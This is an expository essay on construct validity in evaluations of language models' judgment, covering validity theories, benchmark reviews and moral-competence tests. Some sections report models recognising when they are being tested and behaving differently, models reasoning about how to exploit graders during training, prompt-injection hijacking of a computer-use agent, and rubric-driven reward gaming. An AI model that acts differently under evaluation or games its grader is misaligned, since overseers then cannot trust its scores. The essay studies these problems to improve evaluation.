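These calculations assume that the models are independent, but many are related. Developers train new models from old ones, reuse designs and train on much the same internet text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer, using three sets of up to 349 models. Models agreed more in their errors when they had the same developer, the same architecture or a similar size. Two related Llama models from Meta gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. If 25 models came from ten families and the members of each family behaved identically, the interval around 0.30 would run from −0.41 to 0.78.

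An evaluator can allow for this by treating each model family as one unit of analysis, provided the models' lineage is known. Where developers do not disclose it, a method called PhyloLM infers lineage from the models' outputs. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) applied this method to 30 models.

Models also vary widely in size, and larger ones tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the capabilities researchers extract statistically from benchmark scores often reflected model size. Two measures of balance can therefore correlate across models merely because larger models score higher on both.

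In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the approach to AI on the largest scale so far. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with technical problems, and tested whether benchmarks for the same concept rank the models alike. To get realistic margins of error, they resampled whole families instead of single models.

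Some benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, and others test whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones. Their designers meant them to catch opposite faults and, as predicted, models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other.

Method effects were also strong. Desai and colleagues estimated how well a shared concept and a shared scoring format each predicted that two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal would rank models similarly. When they distinguished three formats (multiple choice, free answers with an exact key, and free answers marked by an LLM judge), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and the other two formats, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and a shared concept did not predict similar rankings. A multiple-choice test of refusal ranked models more like other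 multiple-choice tests did than like refusal tests marked by an LLM judge.

This is the same pattern as in the worked matrix, but found in real models. It doesn't prove that the LLM judges cause it, because the benchmarks they mark also require a different kind of answer. But an evaluator who finds that two judge-marked tests of wisdom agree should want a third test that uses no LLM judge.

### Freiesleben's argument for networks

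Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that this network view suits language models better than its two main rivals. One rival, defended by the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires the quality being measured to exist in the model and to cause the score. Freiesleben objects that nobody knows what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an inner attribute. Researchers who look inside models have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. If defenders of the causal view instead define the quality as the behaviour itself, they lose the causal claim, because doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another. They are left with correlations, which the network view already offers.

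The other rival view, from the measurement theorists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, is that validity depends on whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation or use of a score. Freiesleben objects that this gives researchers little help in working out what the quality is. Kane accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need to be supported by a network of relations, so Freiesleben regards this view and the network view as partly complementary.

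He recommends a procedure in four steps:

1. Write the network first, stating which tasks make up the quality and how it relates to other qualities.
2. Build a test for each task, and check that it covers the task and agrees with other tests of it.
3. Combine the tests into a score and see whether its correlations match the predictions.
4. Where they do not match, revise the tests or the network and go round again.

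When theory and results conflict, he would usually suspect the test first, because AI benchmarks are still immature.

Freiesleben's example is reasoning, for which psychologists already have a detailed and well-tested theory of how human abilities relate. That theory may not hold for language models, and he accepts that the network of relations may have to change, but he would still start from the human one. People who hear that a model reasons well will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well, and a network based on human reasoning tests those expectations.

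Borsboom objects to the network view because few psychological terms have enough firm connections to fix their meaning. Freiesleben replies that although psychologists struggle to test the same people on many things, anyone can run the same models on more benchmarks. This reply is only partly convincing, because more benchmarks add predictions without adding models, and 25 models provide only a weak test of each prediction. If an evaluator checks 100 correlations whose true value is zero, about five will look significant by chance.

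His paper ends with a more modest claim that is easier to defend. If a real quality causes the scores, the predicted correlations should appear, so a valid score has to pass this test even on Borsboom's view. If there is no such cause, a good fit still gives people some justification for describing models in terms from human psychology.

### A sample network for balance

Freiesleben does not write a network for balance, so the one below is only an illustration. In it, balance means giving each view the weight it deserves, not equal weight. The table lists predictions about an LLM judge's balance score. The first five rows are predicted correlations across models, and the last three are predicted results of experiments on replies.

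| Other measure, or change | Prediction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Balance by paired prompts | 0.5 or more | Same quality, different method |
| Marks from geriatric nurses without the rubric | 0.4 or more | Same quality, and the nurses know such decisions |
| Admission of uncertainty | 0.2 to 0.5 | A model that ignores missing facts will misjudge how much some considerations matter |
| Eloquence, as readers judge it | Below 0.3 | Good prose can serve a one-sided case |
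| Giving way when the daughter repeats her preference | Negative | Repetition adds no reason |
| Telling the model to argue for the care home | Score falls | The model has to take a side |
| Deleting the father's wishes from a reply | Score falls | The reply now ignores a person it affects |
| Padding a reply with empty sentences | No change | Extra words do not change what the reply weighs |

The evaluator should set the expected size of each correlation before collecting data. Predicting only that a correlation is positive sets too low a bar when larger models do better at almost everything. But a sample of 25 models is too small to distinguish a true correlation of 0.5 from one of 0.3, so the tests in the first five rows can detect only large departures from the predicted sizes.

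The experiments avoid this problem, because the evaluator can edit hundreds of replies from a single model and compare the marks before and after. Cronbach and Meehl also thought that deliberately changing something was more informative than just testing twice. But passing these experiments shows only that the judge can detect crude changes. It might still fail to tell a fairly balanced model from a very balanced one, which it must do to rank them.

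### A study of validity in models' own answers

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychometrics*, report that language models meet the usual standards of convergent and discriminant validity. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3, all long out of date, on a 13-item questionnaire about product recommendations on Amazon. Separate items cover whether the recommendations are useful, whether they are easy to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. A comparison group of 248 people answered the same items.

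By default, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, so there is too little variation to calculate meaningful correlations. The researchers therefore began each of 500 runs per model by supplying a random answer to a randomly chosen question. The model then answered the other questions in random order, with its earlier answers in view.

To test convergent validity, the study measured how strongly each item was related to the rest of its scale, with 0.50 as the minimum. Every item passed except one of LLaMA-2's, which scored 0.48. To test discriminant validity, the study used the standard Fornell-Larcker criterion, which requires each scale to share more variance with its own items than with any other scale. All four models passed. GPT-4o passed comfortably, since its scales correlated with each other at no more than 0.62 and the lowest limit for those correlations was 0.88.

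These results show that the models group the questions as the questionnaire's designers did. They do not show convergent validity in Campbell and Fiske's sense, because every score comes from the same questionnaire and there is no second method. Agreement among items as similar as "It is easy to understand product recommendations" and "It is easy to understand how to use product recommendations" is closer to reliability. The differences between runs also come from the random first answer. A model that starts with a low mark for usefulness and then answers consistently will give low marks to related items, whatever its own tendencies.

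The study also shows how easily a vague prediction can succeed. Li and colleagues counted the models as matching people because usefulness and ease of use were both associated with the intention to buy. But ease of use mattered far more than usefulness among people (0.65 against 0.22), while usefulness mattered more in all four models. The models would have failed to match people if the prediction had also specified which of the two mattered more.

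Other work suggests that models answer questionnaires too consistently for such statistics to be interpreted as they are for people. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of real Lithuanian employees. They warn that overly coherent answers make the usual measures of consistency and discriminant validity look better than they should. In a follow-up audit, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the typical correlation between items was 0.36 for language models and 0.22 for the 263 employees.

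Scores that fit the expected pattern within one method can fail to agree with results from a second. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The scores were related much as theory predicts, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism and −0.37 between valuing fairness and hostile sexism. But the scores had weak or negative correlations with how the same models behaved in tasks. Contreras found that changing only the question format could also produce disagreement. Direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendencies ranked 25 models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07, although each of the five scales built from the direct questions was highly reliable.

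### The lack of an accepted theory of machine wisdom

Critics can object that this approach depends on a theory, and that there is no theory of wisdom in machines. Psychologists disagree about what wisdom is in people, and nobody has established how it should relate to other qualities in a language model. The evaluator would then be making up both the test and the predictions used to check it.

Cronbach and Meehl expected this difficulty. They wrote that a new construct has few connections and a vague meaning, and that further research adds connections and makes the meaning clearer. In 1955 they thought psychologists did not yet know precisely what anxiety was but could still test a measure of it. Campbell and Fiske ask for even less before anyone tests a theory about a trait, only evidence that more than one method can detect the trait and that it differs from other traits. A developer who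 reports balance and eloquence as separate scores already implies both claims.

This reply works only if people agree roughly on what the word means. Cronbach and Meehl describe two psychologists, one who uses "aggressiveness" only for open attacks and another who includes hidden hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test is valid will convince the other that it is not. Balance has the same problem. An evaluator who thinks it means equal space for each side would expect the score to rise as the two sides' word counts become more equal. Someone who thinks it means deserved weight would treat that correlation as a fault, since the danger of another fall may deserve more space than the cost of moving furniture. More data will not settle their disagreement. Each has to publish a definition and a network, and readers who reject the definition have no reason to accept the validation.

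Evaluators may also adopt the vocabulary of this view without testing the relations it requires. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result. AI evaluators have less theory than psychologists and far fewer subjects.

The objection weakens claims of success more than findings of failure. With a thin network and 25 related models, the test is easy to pass, so a developer should not claim much from a balance score that passes. It takes much less theory to establish a failure like the one in the worked matrix. There, the judge's marks for balance and eloquence correlate at 0.75, but its balance marks correlate at only 0.20 with readers' ratings of eloquence. Anyone who thinks balance and eloquence are different has reason to distrust that judge.

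## The view that validity depends on what a score is used to claim

People who hold this view do not call a score valid or invalid until they know what conclusion someone wants to draw from it. For example, a charity that runs a helpline for carers may use a balance score only to learn which of two chatbots mentions the father's side more often, while a developer may use the same score to decide whether its chatbot is fit to advise millions of families.

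Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that researchers validate inferences, not tests. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, developed this idea most fully. His *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) repeats his 1989 definition of validity as an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they base on them. This judgment is a matter of degree, and it can change when someone uses the test on new subjects or in a new setting. For example, scores from a balance rubric may support conclusions about last year's models but not about this year's.

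### Leaving something out and letting something in

Messick describes two ways a score can fail. In construct underrepresentation, the test leaves out part of the quality. In construct-irrelevant variance, something other than the quality consistently affects the score. The care-home rubric has both faults, since it doesn't measure whether a reply weighs the considerations and it gives higher scores to long replies.

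Factors unrelated to what a test is meant to measure can lower or raise scores. Difficult prose in a history test lowers the marks of poor readers who know the history, while a familiar passage in a reading test raises the marks of pupils who have seen it before. A language model similarly scores higher than it should if it has learned which phrases raters reward, such as a closing reminder that every family is different.

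Whether an influence on a score is irrelevant depends on what the score is used to claim. Messick points out that reading skill distorts a score for knowledge of a subject, but is relevant if the score is used to predict success at something that requires both. Similarly, clear prose distorts a score for balance but is relevant to a score for how useful the daughter will find the reply.

Messick also counts the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, but a harmful consequence counts against validity only if it comes from a fault in the measurement. Suppose a health service drops a chatbot because of its low balance score, and carers lose a source of advice they liked. That loss counts against the score's validity if the chatbot scored low only because its replies were short. If the chatbot really was one-sided, Messick would treat the loss as a question of policy.

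### Matching the evidence to the claim

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, turn this view into a procedure for AI evaluations. They ask whether a claim is about something people can observe directly, such as accuracy on a certain textbook's questions, or something abstract, such as reasoning. They also ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about. The further the claim goes beyond the measurement, the more evidence it needs.

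Salaudeen and colleagues' main case is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The narrowest claim is that a model can answer questions of this sort. The evaluator has measured exactly what this claim is about, so she mainly has to show that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds in other settings. Experts wrote the questions, and other experts do much better on them than non-experts, which helps support the claim. They would still want a check for missing topics and a comparison with other science tests.

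An evaluator who makes the wider claim that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general has to show that GPQA scores predict results on something else, such as real graduate examinations. The paper that introduced GPQA includes no such evidence.

The widest claim is that the model has a general ability to reason. To support it, the evaluator also needs evidence that GPQA scores rise with other measures of reasoning and do not merely reflect memorised facts. GPQA's designers began to address this by testing people who could use Google. But those people had a time limit, which may have made the questions harder in a way unrelated to reasoning.

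A score that doesn't support the widest claim can still support the narrowest. An evaluator may be unable to show that her rubric measures good judgment, but still able to show that it detects replies that ignore the father. Salaudeen and colleagues consider this a practical advantage, because nobody can build a new test for every claim.

They also depart from Messick, who treats all evidence about a score as evidence about the construct. In their view, a score that reliably predicts something useful can justify that use even if nobody can define the quality it is meant to measure. If balance marks predicted which replies would lead the daughter's brother to complain, the helpline could use them for that purpose without settling what balance is. A developer that advertises its model's judgment can't defend its scores this way, because it has made a claim about the construct.

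### How benchmark designers defend their claims

Designers often leave this work undone. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that each introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. A keyword search narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to 2,189, a language model cut these to 522, and 29 specialist reviewers selected the final 445. A reviewer then answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the quality its designers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Second reviewers checked 46 of the papers, and agreement between reviewers was moderate, with an average kappa of 0.52 (on a variant of Cohen's measure), so the study's percentages are approximate.

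Most papers (78.2%) defined the quality they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of papers offered any evidence of construct validity, even under a lenient standard that counted using realistic tasks or suggesting that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used margins of error or statistical tests to compare models.

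Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

- Define the quality, state what the definition excludes and measure its parts separately.
- Remove unrelated demands, such as a strict output format, or measure their effect.
- Choose tasks that represent the whole range, not just the ones that are easy to obtain.
- When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
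- Check whether models have already seen the questions, and keep some questions secret.
- Report margins of error, and show how subjective marks vary instead of giving only an average.
- Study the models' mistakes to see whether they are failures of the quality or of something else.
- Explain why success at the tasks supports the claim.

Studying mistakes is probably the easiest of these for a judgment score. An evaluator who reads 50 replies with low marks for balance will soon notice if most of them are short rather than unbalanced.

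Bean and colleagues apply their checklist to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They find GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity where its designers move from claims about "math problems" to claims about "logical reasoning" based on the same scores.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024. It leaves out most of the evaluations that companies publish about their own models, which are more likely to influence release decisions.

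### From marks to a release decision

Michael Kane proposed a way to check such decisions. The evaluator writes down every inference that leads from the marks to the decision, then looks for evidence on each, giving most attention to the weakest. In 1992 Kane illustrated this with a test that assigns students to remedial algebra or to calculus, and examined seven assumptions behind the assignment. Messick noticed that Kane had missed the assumption that strength in some algebra skills can make up for weakness in others. A total score allows this, although calculus may require all of the skills. An average of marks for balance, foresight and admission of uncertainty relies on a similar assumption.

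Kane's method can be applied to Anthropic's evaluation of how well Claude Opus 4.8 follows the company's constitution, which asks for good values and "practical wisdom". Anthropic published the results in May 2026 in the model's system card, its report on the tests. An LLM judge scored the conversations, and Opus 4.8 did better than earlier models on 8 of the 15 dimensions. Four inferences lead from those scores to a decision to release the model.

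| Inference | What has to be true | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| From marks to a score | The marks reflect how well the model followed the constitution in these conversations | Marks from people who know the constitution; conversations with planted violations |
| From the score to similar cases | Other scenarios of the same kind would give nearly the same score | New scenarios; a different investigator model; margins of error |
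| From similar cases to a lasting disposition | The model behaves the same way in real use and when it does not suspect a test | Marks on real conversations; experiments that change whether the model suspects a test |
| From the disposition to release | A model with this disposition is safe enough to release | Tests of other risks; a threshold set in advance; an estimate of the harm if the score is wrong |

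*Constitutional Adherence* describes the method as used on an earlier model. There, the investigator model concentrates on 40 areas where the constitution calls for something different from what any well-behaved model would do, so politeness and harmlessness alone should not earn a high mark. But *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the evaluating models come largely from the same family as the model under test, so they may share its assumptions. Marks from people who know the constitution would help to answer this objection. Anthropic would also have to show that the 15 dimensions are distinct. If one general impression determines most of the marks, coming first on eight dimensions may be little more evidence than coming first on one.

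Whether similar scenarios would give the same score depends partly on sampling. Suppose the marks on one dimension, which run from −3 to +3, have a standard deviation of 1.5. With 1,000 independent conversations, the margin of error for the average would be about 0.09 points. If all the conversations within each of the 40 areas turned out alike, there would effectively be only 40 results, and the margin would be about 0.46 points. Anthropic's broader audit, which uses the same software, does reuse its scenarios. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a web summary, describes 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. Anthropic could reduce this uncertainty fairly easily by writing more scenarios.

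The inference to a lasting disposition is the weakest, because there is evidence against it. Britain's AI Security Institute found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell evaluations from real use with 79% accuracy, compared with 68% for Opus 4.7. This matters only if the model behaves differently in the two. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, the model became somewhat more willing to deceive and to cooperate with misuse. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* explains that the experiment is hard to interpret, because suppressing a meaningless internal pattern reduced the model's remarks about being in a test by about as much. The disturbance itself may therefore have had some effect.

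Newer models recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5's scores for following the constitution had improved, but that it also mentioned being in a test much more often, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of its audit conversations, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Correcting the scores for test awareness would require that estimate.

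A release decision also depends on things the constitution score does not measure. A model can have excellent values and still obey instructions hidden in a web page. In one test of Opus 4.8 at operating a computer, attackers given 200 attempts hijacked it 57% of the time with safeguards on, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that decision-makers decide in advance how much risk they will accept, demand stronger evidence where the possible harm is greater, and publish their reasons.

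Anthropic's risk ratings depend on more than its audit scores. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after reports of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### Rubrics as training rewards

A developer can use a rubric's scores to monitor a model or to train it. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. If the grader is an LLM judge with a rubric, its scores become the reward. A rubric that works for monitoring can fail as a reward, because training strengthens whatever raises the scores, whether or not it is part of the quality the rubric is meant to measure.

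Suppose that 40 of a model's 100 care-home replies weigh the father's wish against the danger of a fall, and the other 60 only list considerations. The LLM judge gives a high mark to 30 of the 40 and, because some of the lists are long, to 12 of the 60. A high mark is then useful evidence of balance, since 30 of the 42 replies that receive one (71%) weigh the considerations. Now suppose that, after training, the model writes a long list every time. All 100 replies get a high mark, but still only 40 weigh the considerations. The share of high marks has risen from 42% to 100% with no gain in balance, and a high mark no longer helps identify which replies are balanced.

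Training might instead have taught the model to weigh considerations, which would also have raised its marks. Which of the two it learns depends partly on which is easier, and writing a longer list is probably easier than improving its judgment. Training makes both of Messick's faults more serious, because it doesn't reward the model for improving at anything the rubric leaves out, and it does reward the model for producing more of anything irrelevant that the rubric gives marks for.

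Some evidence suggests that models in training pay attention to the grader. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* discusses figures from Anthropic's review of that model's reinforcement learning. In about 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated in its written reasoning about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Readings of its internal activity suggested awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes and attempts to exploit one in about 0.5%, though Anthropic considers some of those attempts harmless. The written speculation was not obviously present in the final model, so either the model had stopped speculating or its written reasoning no longer showed it.

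These figures cover graders in general, not just rubrics, and they do not show how much marks rose without an improvement in quality. To measure this, a developer could train a model on the balance rubric while geriatric nurses who have never seen the rubric regularly mark samples of its replies. If the rubric marks kept rising after the nurses' marks had levelled off, further training on the rubric would be doing little to improve the balance of the replies.

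Even a developer that never trains on the marks can overfit to them by choosing the version of a model that scores best. Bean and colleagues warn that repeated efforts to improve on a popular benchmark favour techniques that suit that benchmark in particular, even when everyone acts in good faith. Chance also inflates the highest score. If 20 versions are equally balanced and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest score will be about 0.19 points too high on average. The developer can correct this by testing the chosen version on new prompts. But new prompts won't correct a preference for long lists, because the LLM judge will apply the same rubric to the new replies.

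### The objection that this makes validity too broad

Critics of this view say that it makes validity too broad to test. If the meaning of a score, its uses and their consequences all count, no study could settle whether the score is valid, and a developer could always point to some part of the argument that went well. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that people use "validity" for two incompatible concerns: how well evidence supports a claim about what a score means, and how well it supports using the score for some purpose. He thinks the two need different methods.

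Messick answered this kind of complaint by arguing that values are part of a score's meaning from the start, because words such as "competence" and "intelligence" carry them. Wisdom is an even clearer example, since calling a model wise comes close to recommending its advice. This explains why evaluators can't leave values out, but it doesn't show that the word "validity" should cover both of Cizek's concerns. A score can measure balance accurately and still be a poor reason to release a model, and calling such a score invalid would only cause confusion.

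Cizek's distinction is compatible with Kane's method. In the Opus 4.8 example, the first three inferences concern what the score means, and the last concerns its use. Evidence can also count against each inference separately, whereas a single verdict on the whole chain would be hard to test. If new scenarios changed the ranking of the models, the inference to similar cases would fail. If the marks dropped in real conversations, the inference to a lasting disposition would fail.

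A more serious difficulty is that developers are not required to write down the chain of inferences. In July 2026, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date "on our automated behavioral audit". The audit scores support this narrow claim. Many readers will ignore the last five words and conclude that the model is safer to use, which requires every other inference in the chain. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that the people who measure, the people who make claims and the people who act on them are often different and have different incentives. A developer can therefore publish evidence for the narrow claim while its customers rely on the broader one, which nobody has supported with evidence.

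## The view that the quality itself must produce the score

A mercury thermometer measures temperature because heat makes mercury expand. Some psychologists think that every valid measure needs a causal link of this kind. On this view, if one chatbot gets a 4 for balance and another gets a 2, a difference in balance must have caused the difference in scores. Agreement among raters and correlations with other measures can be evidence of such a link, but they can also appear without it.

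### A causal definition of validity

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They complain that validity theory had come to concentrate on meaning, knowledge and correlation, when it should ask what exists and what causes what. In *Validity and Truth*, they say that a test is valid for an attribute if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

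Messick treated validity as a judgment about evidence and a matter of degree. On the causal view, validity is a fact about the test, and evidence affects only how confident people can be about it. A balance rubric might therefore be valid before anyone had checked it, or invalid even though many studies seemed to support it.

Correlations can't establish whether a test measures balance, because they don't show what produced them. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure reading ability. Two balance scores can likewise correlate because both depend on model size. A valid measure can also fail to correlate with anything. If ten chatbots were equally balanced, their scores would differ only by random error, and an evaluator who looked only at correlations might reject a valid rubric.

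### Changing one detail at a time

An experiment can provide causal evidence that a correlation can't. An evaluator can't directly adjust a chatbot's balance, but she can change what it has to respond to and see whether its advice changes.

Suppose she sends the daughter's message to a chatbot 100 times, and it recommends the care home in 40 of its replies. She then changes one fact, so that the father now wants to move, and the chatbot recommends the home in 85 replies. When she restores his wish to stay and changes only the colour of the daughter's car, it does so in 43. The rise of 45 points is far too large to be due to chance, while the difference of 3 points is well within the margin of error. That margin is about 14 points with 100 replies to each version, and she would need about 740 replies to each to reduce it to 5 points.

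A change of wording that leaves the facts the same should not affect the advice. "My dad keeps saying he won't leave" and "my father still refuses to move" call for the same advice. The advice can either change or stay the same after each kind of change, relevant or irrelevant, so there are four possible results.

| | Irrelevant change: same advice | Irrelevant change: different advice |
|---|---|---|
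| Relevant change: different advice | The model responds to this consideration | The model responds to many things, and the consideration may be only one of them |
| Relevant change: same advice | The model gives fixed advice, or other considerations outweigh this one | The model responds to the wrong things |

Only the top-left result supports a claim that the father's wishes affect the advice as they should, and only if the advice moves in the right direction. A chatbot that recommended the care home less often once the father wanted to go there would also be responding to his wishes, but in the wrong direction.

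The bottom-left result is the hardest to interpret. If the father has advanced dementia and leaves the gas on, his wish to stay may affect how the family arranges the move without affecting whether he should move. An evaluator can reduce this problem by choosing close cases, where one consideration could tip the decision. She can also record how strongly the model recommends an option and what else it suggests.

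These experiments change the prompt, which tests the chatbot, but Borsboom and colleagues' definition is about the score. Balance has to affect the replies, and the replies have to affect the score. Suppose a second chatbot recommends the care home about 40 times in 100 whatever the father wants, but always writes a graceful paragraph about his feelings. If an LLM judge gives both chatbots a 4 for balance, the scores don't reflect a difference that the experiments revealed. The judge can be tested by editing replies and scoring them again, as in the sample network for balance.

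### Moral performance and moral competence

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) applies similar reasoning to ethics. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one co-author's university, its main distinction is between moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate answers, and moral competence, which is producing them because of morally relevant considerations. Most tests measure performance, and the co-author, the philosopher Joshua May, objects to researchers who describe good performance as moral expertise.

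Models have read the standard moral questions and what people wrote about them, so a good answer may come from memory, or from skill at guessing what the questioner wants to hear. Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial questions, which are new to the model and designed to defeat such guessing. In one, artificial insemination makes a father the half-brother of his own child. A model that relies on resemblance to familiar cases might object to incest, though none has taken place.

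Models are also brittle, meaning small changes in a question can produce very different answers. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. The remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and formats.

The adversarial questions are designed to expose failures. To confirm competence, an evaluator also has to see the model succeed for the right reason. Haas and colleagues suggest writing questions with replaceable details, some relevant and some not. For example, a competent model should judge that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable when it protects a surprise party, and its judgment should not change with the day of the week on which the lie is told.

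The last difficulty is that moral standards vary between cultures and between areas of life, and no test design removes it. It affects even the choice of details. If the daughter mentions a spare bedroom, some families would think this nearly decides the question and others would think it hardly matters, so an evaluator who classes the bedroom as irrelevant has already taken a side. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort.

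May doubts current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might have it. May also argues that nobody has adequate tests for moral competence, so this doubt is no better supported than the claims of expertise May is responding to.

### What matching verdicts leaves out

Most researchers have used the simpler test of whether a model reaches the same verdict as people do. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethics of language models. All but one asked the models for verdicts, and 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard such as the opinions of paid online workers. Only 33 asked for a justification, and three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information before judging.

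*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares this approach to testing a system's mathematics by asking it to predict people's answers. A perfect predictor would repeat people's common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. Similarly, a chatbot could learn that most people on a forum favour keeping parents at home and match their verdicts without considering the father's falls.

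None of the 69 papers tested whether a model's justification was the real basis for its verdict. This is the most serious gap for the causal view, because a rubric for good judgment usually gives marks for stated reasons. If the reasons played no part in the advice, those marks reflect the model's skill at writing justifications. The experiment with changed details is one way to check whether they did. A chatbot that says it recommended staying because of the father's wishes should change its advice, or at least its reasons, when those wishes change.

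Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it* summarises a study in the journal *AI and Ethics* in which leading models said they felt conflicted over hard ethical choices but then chose decisively. This gives some reason to doubt the conflict they expressed, but doesn't prove it was empty, since people can also feel torn and act firmly. An evaluator who rewards admissions of uncertainty should therefore check whether the uncertainty affects the advice.

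Snoswell and colleagues would judge models by the standard people apply to one another in societies where reasonable people disagree. By that standard, a reasonable adviser stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, gives adequate reasons for them, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. The standard suits the care-home case, but the causal question remains because Snoswell and colleagues also want the stated reasons to be the ones that actually led to the verdict.

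### When nobody points out what matters

The writer of a typical test question has already reduced a situation to a few sentences, nearly all of them important. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the job and marking the model on the last 1%. Real messages mix important details with unimportant ones, and the researchers call the ability to pick out the important ones moral sensitivity.

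Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments to see how much difference this makes. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to analyse short moral scenarios in five steps:

- identify the morally relevant features
- give each feature a weight
- explain why it matters
- reach an overall judgment
- say what further information would help

Members of the public answered the same questions. Other members of the public, 590 in the first experiment and 586 in the second, then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each step.

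The first experiment used 12 scenarios from published research. No model did significantly worse than the human group on any step, and four of the six did significantly better at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o had the largest advantage, equivalent to winning about 58% of comparisons with the human answers.

In the second experiment, the researchers used 12 new scenarios that left out morally loaded language and did not point to the relevant features. Three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had been ahead in the first experiment, would have won about 41% of comparisons. It and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion.

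The result fits the idea that earlier tests overstated the models' ability, but the design can't show that the missing cues caused the fall, because the two experiments used different scenarios, human respondents and raters. The published paper is also unclear about how irrelevant details were handled. It refers to three strategies for writing the scenarios but lists only two, whereas an earlier version by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) includes a third, deliberately adding irrelevant information. A cleaner test would add such details to one scenario and keep everything else the same.

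Several people responded to each scenario, and the researchers compared the models with the best response, so the human answers were also not typical. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive and their failure in the second less damaging.

The raters are a further weakness. On average, about 73% of the raters in a comparison chose the majority option. With eight to twelve raters per comparison, random choices would have produced about 61 to 64%. Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than the general public on any step. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or lay raters may not notice when it does. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style may also have affected the choices. A causal account of these scores would therefore have to include the raters' tastes.

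### Naming considerations and using them

Seth Lazar, who worked on both papers, now thinks the set of 12 scenarios was too small. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he describes a larger successor that presents the same case with and without distractions, such as irrelevant details, unrelated chat history and emotional stories. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports the results for 1,000 generated cases and eight models. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists remained similar. Lazar concludes that moral sensitivity in short written cases "basically seems solved". A very small model failed the test badly, but he allows that it may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

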